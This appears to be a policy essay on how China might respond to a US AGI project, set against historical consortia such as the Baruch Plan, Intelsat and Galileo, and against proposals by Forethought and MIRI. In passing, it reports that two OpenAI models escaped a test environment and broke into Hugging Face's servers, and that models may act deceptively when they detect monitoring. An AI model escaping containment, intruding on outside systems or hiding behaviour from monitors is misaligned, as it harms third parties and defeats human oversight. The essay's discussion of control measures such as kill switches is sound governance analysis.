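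In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training their models on the outputs of American models without permission (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, in part through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide who is sending the requests. They said Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

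The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and think the Chinese government likely knew about it. But the government may have known about it without ordering it, so the advisory is weak evidence of a state campaign. The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but both came out after mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, so the original version could not have used them, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have.

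Independent evidence supports the broader accusation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the outputs of American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that military researchers were also training on these outputs. The researchers published much of this themselves, so they evidently did not consider it shameful.

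Reuters links the practice to China's efforts to offset tighter American limits on its access to chips. The three agencies say the practice has significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs, but Zhou credits Chinese companies' own low-cost, efficient methods.

This disagreement matters for a project that hopes to use its lead for a safety pause. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but does little to get it past. If the project kept its best models private, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy and would have to cover the remaining distance by themselves. Let L be the project's lead at the pace Chinese companies manage with copying, and let r be the fraction of that pace they could keep up without it. The project could then pause for

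L / r

Suppose, hypothetically, that L is 8 months. If Chinese companies would move at half speed without copying (r = 0.5), the project can pause for 16 months. If copying helps them only a little and r is 0.9, it can pause for about 9 months. The American agencies' account implies a low r, which would make a closed project look considerably better for safety.

But that benefit comes from withholding the models, which separate companies could also do, though they would lose the income from selling access. A closed project would also give China a stronger reason to steal the weights, since it could no longer learn from the models' answers.

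### Evidence of espionage

There is better public evidence of conventional espionage against the chip industry than against AI companies. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 of extensive Chinese espionage programmes that included recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. Recruitment may have helped China more than stolen documents did. Reuters' sources said the EUV prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. A single AGI project would employ many people with similarly valuable knowledge, and some would eventually leave.

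*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The allegation alone doesn't show that any technology was transferred.

Harris and Harris's claim that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American AI company goes well beyond this evidence. The evidence also doesn't show that China has stolen the weights of a leading model or tried to sabotage one. China's best-documented response to exclusion is copying technology and building its own.

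If China got AGI first, the United States might respond similarly, since CNAS advises it to be ready to copy or steal the technology. CNAS also advises Washington to keep American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development. A Chinese strategist could recommend the same two policies toward the United States.

### Whether China is trying to build AGI

A country already racing to AGI would respond differently to an American AGI project than a country with other priorities would. CNAS considered four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concluded that none of them is enough to explain Chinese policy on its own. It describes China's approach as a messy and still-developing mix of all four.

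Much of the official interest is in using AI. The government's "AI+" programme aims to put it into factories, services and public administration. Yang describes AI as a tool of production rather than an independent mind, and lists China's advantages as electricity, a complete industrial base, plentiful data, many places to apply AI and a state that can concentrate resources. None of these is specific to AGI, although the state could direct resources towards it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in progress other than AGI to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. If chip shortages are part of the reason, some of China's apparent lack of interest in AGI may reflect limited means rather than preference, and could disappear once it has more chips.

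China's AI companies are more ambitious. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

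If Chinese leaders share that belief, they might treat an American AGI project mainly as an economic and military challenge and respond by speeding up their own AI development. They would be unlikely to risk a war over it. MAIM depends on a rival expecting something much worse than falling behind. But the companies' plans for self-improving AI could change what Chinese leaders expect, perhaps quickly.

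CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence without spending or risking too much, and might sometimes fail. If China believed this, it would see less need to stop an American project before it succeeded, because it would have time to respond afterwards.

### Chinese reactions to American superintelligence

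China's foreign ministry responded politely to President Trump's use of the term "super intelligence", saying on 26 September 2026 that it "attaches importance" to the new name, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This does not read like the response of a government that fears for its survival, though diplomats would probably not reveal such a fear in public.

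Commentators have been blunter, and many blame the American system more than the technology. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, *Who Takes the Blame If AI Runs Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) called loss of control a real risk. The commentary, on the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi, faulted the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. It also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

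In *The People Holding the “Deadly Weapon” Are What We Should Fear Most*, Yu Yongjie (2026) accuses American AI companies of gambling with people's lives, but also describes the American government as a spokesman for capital. On that view, replacing the companies with a national project would change little, even if Americans wanted the project for safety reasons.

Zhou thinks Washington is already tightening national control over AI. He cites the treasury secretary's push for leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a government-designated vehicle. He also notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he takes as a sign of deep contradictions within the American government over who controls AI. Zhou might therefore be less surprised by a formal national project than by a government united behind it.

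China's security chief seems at least as worried about politics at home. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke similarly described Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chinese leaders who fear this might worry about what an American project would let people do inside China, even if the project never threatened China's military position.

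The official language became more alarming in November. Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" an AI's goals might come to conflict with human expectations, and that humanity's survival could be at stake. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, said that no equally authoritative Chinese outlet had used stronger words about existential risk. Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

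Fear of losing control of AI gives China a reason to want a safety agreement and to welcome evidence that an American project is careful. But if China became convinced that the project was reckless, the same fear would give it a reason to sabotage the project.

Some Chinese experts' reasoning about AGI is close to that of Western safety researchers. Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a cybersecurity centre under China's industry ministry, argues in *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need?* that society should want AGI only if people can observe, trace and restrain what it does. He doubts that developers can build it first and add guardrails later, because models may behave deceptively when they detect monitoring. If an American project shared safety evidence, some experts in China could understand it.

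China is also building its own institution. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not a solo by one country. Xinhua's *Let AI Continually Improve the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026) describes the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build up their own AI. *Let AI, the Swift Horse, Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), on Qiushi's website, says China will offer those countries 5,000 training places over five years. If the United States formed a consortium of allies, China would already have an organisation in which to gather many of the excluded countries.

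### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In May they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Ng lists better communication about AI risks among the agreements from the first two meetings, along with new bodies for trade and investment and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

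The official Chinese account of the November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump went further the next day, saying they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, as jacquesthibs reports. Xinhua's account mentions neither agreement. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could eventually give the talks on AI more substance.

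But the American and Chinese governments kept talking about AI safety despite new chip restrictions, accusations of distillation and a spy scandal. Chip controls could have made China's negotiators more stubborn, just as the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin's more stubborn. The continued talks mildly support the view that China can resent exclusion and still cooperate on shared dangers.

But talking requires little of either side, and it suits both while they negotiate over tariffs and farm exports. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng he thought agricultural trade much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The leaders have announced nothing that gives China a share of control over American AI or inspectors in American data centres. It is unclear whether the channel would survive the launch of a national AGI project, which would give China more to discuss but also more reason to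 walk out.

### Europe's fear of dependence

Europe's position is more awkward than China's, because the Dutch government helps the United States keep EUV machines from China while other European officials worry about what American companies and governments could withhold from Europe. According to Zhou, Europe imports 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia and relies heavily on American capital. Zhou also reports that only 13% of EU companies use AI.

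The European Union's main response is to build large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. Zhou puts the fund for them at €20 billion. For comparison, Stargate, a single American computing programme, is planned at $500 billion.

These plans concern general capacity to run and develop AI, and nobody has presented them as a European AGI project. They could become the base for one if the United States shut its allies out. But a gigafactory full of Nvidia chips would leave Europe dependent on the United States, despite its aim of reducing that dependence, and Washington could slow a European counterproject by restricting the chips.

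American companies can also change their plans for commercial reasons. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended a project in north-east England that would have used between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. Zhou attributes the decision to British industrial electricity prices, about four times those in the United States, and to waits of three to eight years for a grid connection.

Europe can reduce its dependence more cheaply by using other countries' models. Zhou says its strategy of diversifying suppliers includes Chinese models with open weights. A European company can download such a model and run it on its own servers, and neither Washington nor Beijing can then switch it off. This clearly appeals to an ally that lost access to two leading American models in June 2026. Using these models is much less hostile than sabotage and much easier than building AGI. But it would give Chinese developers more users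 and influence, and encourage the publishing of weights, which can't be undone.

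## Past consortia that admitted or shut out rivals

No government has offered China a share in an AGI project, but great powers have made and refused such offers over other technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed that the Soviet Union join it in putting atomic energy under international control. In the 1960s the United States founded a satellite network that the Soviets could have joined but didn't. Europe brought China into a navigation system in 2003 and pushed China out within five years. China has never had a place on the International Space Station.

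### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, whose 12 members included the Soviet Union. Most of the plan came from a State Department report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that inspectors alone could not stop a country from turning civilian plants to military use, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to run every dangerous plant.

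*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's text of Baruch's speech, proposes giving the Authority control of the world's uranium and the sole right to research atomic explosives. The Authority would have to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. Its monopoly would make cheating easier to spot, since any dangerous plant in other hands would be an "unambiguous danger signal". The plan is the closest historical counterpart to a single global AGI project with the main rival inside it.

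The Authority's plants would have been dangerous because a country could seize those on its territory and use them to build a bomb. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build one from scratch, but only 12 months with a seized plant. The State Department report proposed spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain much if the Authority collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

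Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union had made the veto a major condition of joining the United Nations, and it could count on only Poland to vote with it in the commission. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless because the other countries could go to war with a country that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rules said. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had stressed the issue so much at home that he left himself little room to compromise.

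The order of concessions mattered more. According to Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT*, the United States would hand over its know-how first, then its plants and nuclear material, and finally its weapons laboratories and bombs. But the Authority would start with a survey of the world's uranium, so foreigners would enter the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up any bombs. The Soviets were relying on the secrecy of their industrial sites for protection against atomic attack. Wallace said they had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to show both at once.

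Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey, having given up very little. An AGI consortium that started by inspecting Chinese data centres and shared its own model weights last would look much the same to the Chinese government.

### The Soviet reply

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. Countries would stop making atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, with no international inspectors. The American ambassador in Moscow called this a "thoroughly disingenuous proposition" in a telegram to Washington (Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

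The Soviet position later softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows, from documents in Stalin's files, that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a commission whose inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. Countries would keep their own plants, and the commission could only make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied. Goldschmidt, then advising the French delegation, told his colleagues the next day that this was a new concession. He later thought the proposal very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

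At Baruch's insistence, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the principles of his plan for international control of atomic energy on 30 December 1946. Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor six days earlier. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

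### Could any offer have succeeded?

Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was ten months old when Baruch presented his plan, and the negotiations did not slow it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Many American officials didn't want to give up the bomb, partly because they expected the United States to be the only country that had it for years. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Changes that might have saved it include Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, and leaders who were far more worried about an arms race.

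Goldschmidt has more regrets that the Soviet plan of 1947 wasn't adopted. He argues that something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if every country had accepted it by 1948, would probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. The United States had so few bombs at the time that it could hardly have hidden a significant number. But he doesn't show that Stalin would have kept to such a treaty.

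The record makes it very unlikely that Stalin would have accepted Baruch's terms. It is weaker evidence of how he would have responded to a fairer offer, because nobody made him one. In the same remark, Gromyko said Stalin knew that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin refused partly because he expected Truman to keep the bomb, their situation was closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma, and reliable proof of American restraint might have made him more willing to agree.

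Some Americans wanted to turn the offer into an ultimatum. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The US government never did this, but members of an AGI consortium might be tempted to issue a similar threat. If China declined to join, hawks inside the consortium could take the refusal as proof that China wanted AGI for aggression.

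### Intelsat

The United States founded Intelsat with its allies in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. It was well ahead in the technology and could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States brought in partners mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to keep the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly that would have served only rich countries. An American company, Comsat, managed the system.

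Members voted according to their expected use of the network. The founding treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) gave the United States 61% of the votes, the European members 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan a combined 8.5%. On fourteen important subjects, the United States needed another 12.5 points, so it needed some European votes. But if a dispute over matters such as budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 more points, so the Europeans could no longer block a decision by themselves.

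American officials had decided in 1962 to negotiate outside the United Nations, partly because they feared the Soviets would stall. The finished treaty was still open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union, so the Soviets could have joined, but on terms they had not helped to write.

Those terms would have given it very little power. All newcomers together could hold at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall only to

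61 × 0.83 = 50.6%

Even if the Soviet Union had obtained all 17 points, an important decision would have needed about 63 points (50.6 + 12.5), and the founders would still have had 83. The Soviets could not have blocked anything without help from America's allies. Their actual share would have been much smaller, because the formula relied on international telephone traffic and most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic.

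The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies. Each member had one vote, in pointed contrast to Intelsat. Intersputnik remained tiny in comparison and did the United States almost no harm. Forethought notes that the Soviets had little reason to want an international system.

America's allies pressed harder. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology, so they settled for a promise to renegotiate the terms within a few years, when they expected to be stronger. The new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the vote at 40%, took management away from Comsat by 1979 and made regional systems easier to set up.

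European countries kept developing their own satellites and rockets even as members of Intelsat. France and Germany developed two experimental satellites called Symphonie, which the United States agreed to launch only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane.

The allies' position grew stronger over time because the American technological lead was shrinking. The first country to build AGI might instead pull further ahead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for immediate control.

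### Galileo and BeiDou

The European Union started Galileo, its satellite navigation system, as a counterproject to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Anyone could use GPS free of charge, but the Europeans, though allies of the United States, disliked depending on a system the American military controlled.

China joined the Galileo satellite project in October 2003 and pledged about €200 million. According to Casarini (2013), in *The EU-China partnership*, European leaders hoped that working together would build trust and encourage China to develop along Western lines, while Chinese leaders wanted a stronger Europe that could help counterbalance the United States. Washington objected that the Europeans were indirectly helping to modernise China's army, according to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*.

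The agreement promised China only a limited role in Galileo. It covered research, manufacturing and market development, but left Galileo's encrypted government service, security features and critical controls to a possible later agreement. The parties also planned a joint steering committee, which would normally meet once a year. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement On a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), which contains the text, notes that the agreement had still not come into force in August 2007. Once it did, either side could leave with three months' notice.

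China also had a place in the Joint Undertaking, the body that managed Galileo's development. At the end of 2006, Europe closed that body, passed its work to a new Supervisory Authority and denied China a seat on it for security reasons. "The Chinese felt insulted and disrespected", an observer told The Christian Science Monitor (*China asserts itself in GPS turf war*, 2009). Europe's plan to finance Galileo partly with private money had also collapsed, which left less room for outside investors. In July 2008 the European Commission excluded Chinese contractors from the next phase, citing unfair competition, weak protection of intellectual property and China's failure to open its own public contracts to Europeans.

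European politics had also changed. Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, and Casarini describes them as slightly more sympathetic to Washington. Whether an AGI consortium kept its promises to China would likewise depend on which countries belonged to it later and who governed them.

China already had its own navigation system, BeiDou. It launched the first two satellites in 2000, and the 2003 agreement acknowledged the programme's "advanced state". China launched the first second-generation satellite in April 2007, more than a year before Europe excluded the Chinese contractors, and completed the global system in 2020.

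Europe's decision to shut China out of Galileo may have made a global version of BeiDou more urgent, though it did not cause BeiDou itself. If China had trusted Galileo, it could have been content with a regional system for longer. According to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, a representative of China's state space company told a conference in Brussels, "We were invited, and then we were uninvited", and added that China simply kept going.

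The dispute did other damage. China announced that it would transmit on the frequency Europe wanted for its encrypted service, so Europe would find it hard to jam the Chinese signal in a war without jamming its own. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, saw this as deliberate retaliation. A European official at the same conference acknowledged that Chinese participation in EU research had dropped in all areas, though he thought it was recovering.

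### The space station and Tiangong

The International Space Station partnership admitted Russia, a former enemy of the United States, but not China, a rising power. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to give Russian rocket engineers work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries such as Iran. Russia had been planning its own new station, Mir-2, and the core module it had built for it became part of the shared station instead.

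Russia had real control over the International Space Station, because the station could not work without it. The Russian section provided most of the thrust that kept the station in orbit, and the American section provided most of the electricity. After the United States retired the space shuttle in 2011, its astronauts depended on Russian capsules for nine years. The two countries kept running the station together even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

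China never became a partner, although a Chinese vice-minister said in 2007 that his country hoped to join. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, who was worried about espionage and human rights. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it.

Five months later, China launched Tiangong-1, a small laboratory for practising the techniques it would need for a full station. The Wolf Amendment can't have prompted this, because the spacecraft was nearly ready to launch when the amendment passed. Chinese leaders had approved a human spaceflight programme in 1992, with a space station as its final stage, a year before the Americans invited Russia. China launched the core of its permanent station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished assembling the three main modules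 in 2022. It also invited other countries, through the United Nations, to propose experiments for the station.

Some safety cooperation survived. In early 2021 NASA exchanged data with China on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. Each side needed the other's data to protect its own spacecraft, and sharing it gave away no valuable technology. Evidence about a dangerous fault in an AI model would be just as useful to a rival, but it might reveal much more about how the model works.

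### Control, timing and military power

| Rival and project | What the rival could have | Who held control | The rival's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan | A seat on a world authority, without a veto over punishment | A body with a pro-American majority | Crash programme began ten months before the offer |
| Soviet Union, Intelsat | Membership with a small vote | The United States, with some allied influence | Intersputnik, founded seven years after Intelsat |
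| China, Galileo | Contracts and research, but no say over security | The EU | First satellites launched three years before China joined |
| Russia, International Space Station | Joint operation of a station that needed its modules | Shared | Gave up Mir-2 |
| China, International Space Station | Nothing | The existing partners | Station approved before Russia's invitation |

Members without control still built rival systems. China kept working on BeiDou while it was a partner in Galileo, and the Europeans used their time in Intelsat to become less dependent on the Americans. Only Russia gave up a competing project, and it was the only rival whose partners could not easily do without it. This supports giving a rival real control, but it is a single case. Russia in 1993 could also barely afford its own space station, whereas China today can afford an AI programme.

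Exclusion seems to have sped up rival systems more than it caused them. China's BeiDou and Tiangong programmes and the Soviet bomb programme all began before the exclusion that people often blame for them. A country strong enough to be worth inviting has usually started already. China has already started on advanced AI, so a seat in an AGI consortium would be unlikely to stop its companies, though it might slow them. None of the four cases shows by how much, because nobody knows how fast BeiDou or Tiangong would have advanced if China had stayed in the shared projects.

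Civilian satellites and space stations are a poor guide to a technology that leaders expect to decide military power. Countries could share Intelsat partly because their armed forces had separate, classified satellites. The Galileo partnership did not include the encrypted service, which had possible military uses. An AGI project would have trouble separating civilian from military uses, since the same model could design both medicines and weapons. For this reason, Forethought suggests limiting full membership to close allies, which would exclude China.

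The Baruch Plan, which failed, is a better comparison on this point, but agreement on AGI could be even harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after an attack, whereas they see no obvious limit of this kind for AI. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and could still protect itself. Chinese leaders may not expect to be safe if they reach superintelligence four years late, so they would have more reason than Stalin did to insist on control from the start. But the benefits of AGI could be so large that even a small, reliable share would be worth more than anything Intelsat or Galileo offered.

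Duplication also had much milder consequences in space than it would in AGI development, where a second project would make the first less safe. A receiver that uses both Galileo and BeiDou can be more accurate than one that uses either alone, and a second space station does not endanger the first.

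## Designs for including rivals in an AGI project

In past shared projects, rivals mostly kept building their own systems, especially when they had little control over the shared one. Nobody has tested an AGI project that includes China, but several researchers have worked out what one might offer it. The offers range from a small share of the profits to equal control over an agreement to stop.

### Intelsat for AGI

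Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts, a stricter definition than usual. The project would go on to build superintelligence.

The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei". Other governments and very large companies could also buy shares.

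| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Governments vote in proportion to their equity, and companies have no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values it trains into the AI, and deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights.

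Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts that in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses.

He also wants to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing power would be in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders consented.

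Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split a secret key among governments. In the simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. A more complicated curve can raise the number of points needed to six.

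Splitting the weights mainly protects stored copies, because the project has to decrypt them to run the model. The kill switches matter more once the model is running, but MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept them. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the United States owned half, its allies could destroy the other half but could not stop the United States from using its own.

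Non-members could still benefit if they were "in good standing", meaning that they had verifiably kept below the training limit and had not attacked members. They would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other non-members off from AI-related trade.

### The offer as Beijing might see it

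MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. As a member, China could buy the advanced chips that American export controls now deny it. Even as a non-member in good standing, it would get part of the reserved 10%, half of which is split equally among countries and half by population. With about a sixth of the world's people, China would get roughly 0.9% of the project, which could be worth a very large sum if AGI transformed the economy. In return, China would have to give up independent frontier development, its main protection if the United States broke its word.

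Its votes would be a weak substitute. Suppose that China bought all 23% of the equity on sale and that the reserved shares also carried votes. China would then have about 24% of the votes, but it would need more than a third to block a major decision. Even if every other country outside the founding group voted with China, their combined share, including China's, would be only 33%. The founders would hold the other 67%, just over two-thirds, so China could not block a major decision unless at least one founder did not vote with the others.

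It could be worse off if companies bought the shares. Companies cannot vote, and if the project ignored their shares when counting votes, the American share would be

52 / 77 = 67.5%

The United States alone would then have two-thirds of the votes. Only the rule requiring six founders to agree would restrain it, and the draft treaty omits that rule. Chinese lawyers would notice this, although MacAskill evidently doesn't intend it, since he says the United States gets 52% of the votes.

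The founders could also decide, without China's consent, whether China was in good standing, and they could amend the treaty. China would have no part of the encryption key and no kill switch. The arrangement is temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This raises the commitment problem again, because the United States could be negotiating the permanent terms when it needed China least.

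The plan also has parts that would alarm Beijing. MacAskill wants the project to be decisively ahead of its competitors, and he suggests that suppliers might promise not to sell to countries that are not in good standing, possibly including China and Russia. He lists racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a global project under the United Nations.

However, a project run by the United States alone might offer China nothing, and the allies' keys and switches could restrain Washington in ways that also protect China. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, recommends benefiting and reassuring outsiders because they might otherwise steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres.

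MacAskill and Hadshar still don't want to give authoritarian governments much formal power over a project that might become a world government. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did. The worry doesn't depend on this survey, which is weak evidence about how governments would use their votes.

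MacAskill has also become more hesitant about any international AGI project. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have limited effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. If he is right, there is less reason to build such a project and less reason for China to fear one.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) would give China as much control as the United States, but over a halt to AI progress instead of an AGI project. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. The halt would begin before AI could automate AI research and might last decades. One possible condition for ending it is a globally monitored development project, so the agreement might postpone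 a shared project instead of replacing it.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Each country could veto the decisions of a technical body that tracks chips and sets limits.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
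| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the computing power they allow, and MacAskill would let members use up to 1,000 times the limit for training without permission.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without getting it, but could hardly carry out a banned run.

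Better algorithms would gradually defeat a limit based only on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in just over six years. They would therefore ban research into more efficient AI as well. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum abroad.

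If either country suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Its rival would then have to rely on spies, satellites and the inspectors already at the declared facilities.

*Local detours on A Narrow Path* examines another proposed superintelligence treaty and argues that it would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. The same problem could affect MIRI's protection for whistleblowers, which would require the Chinese government to let its citizens report state secrets to foreigners.

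The agreement puts a threat much like MAIM's into a treaty. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its work, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The agreement could also include kill switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

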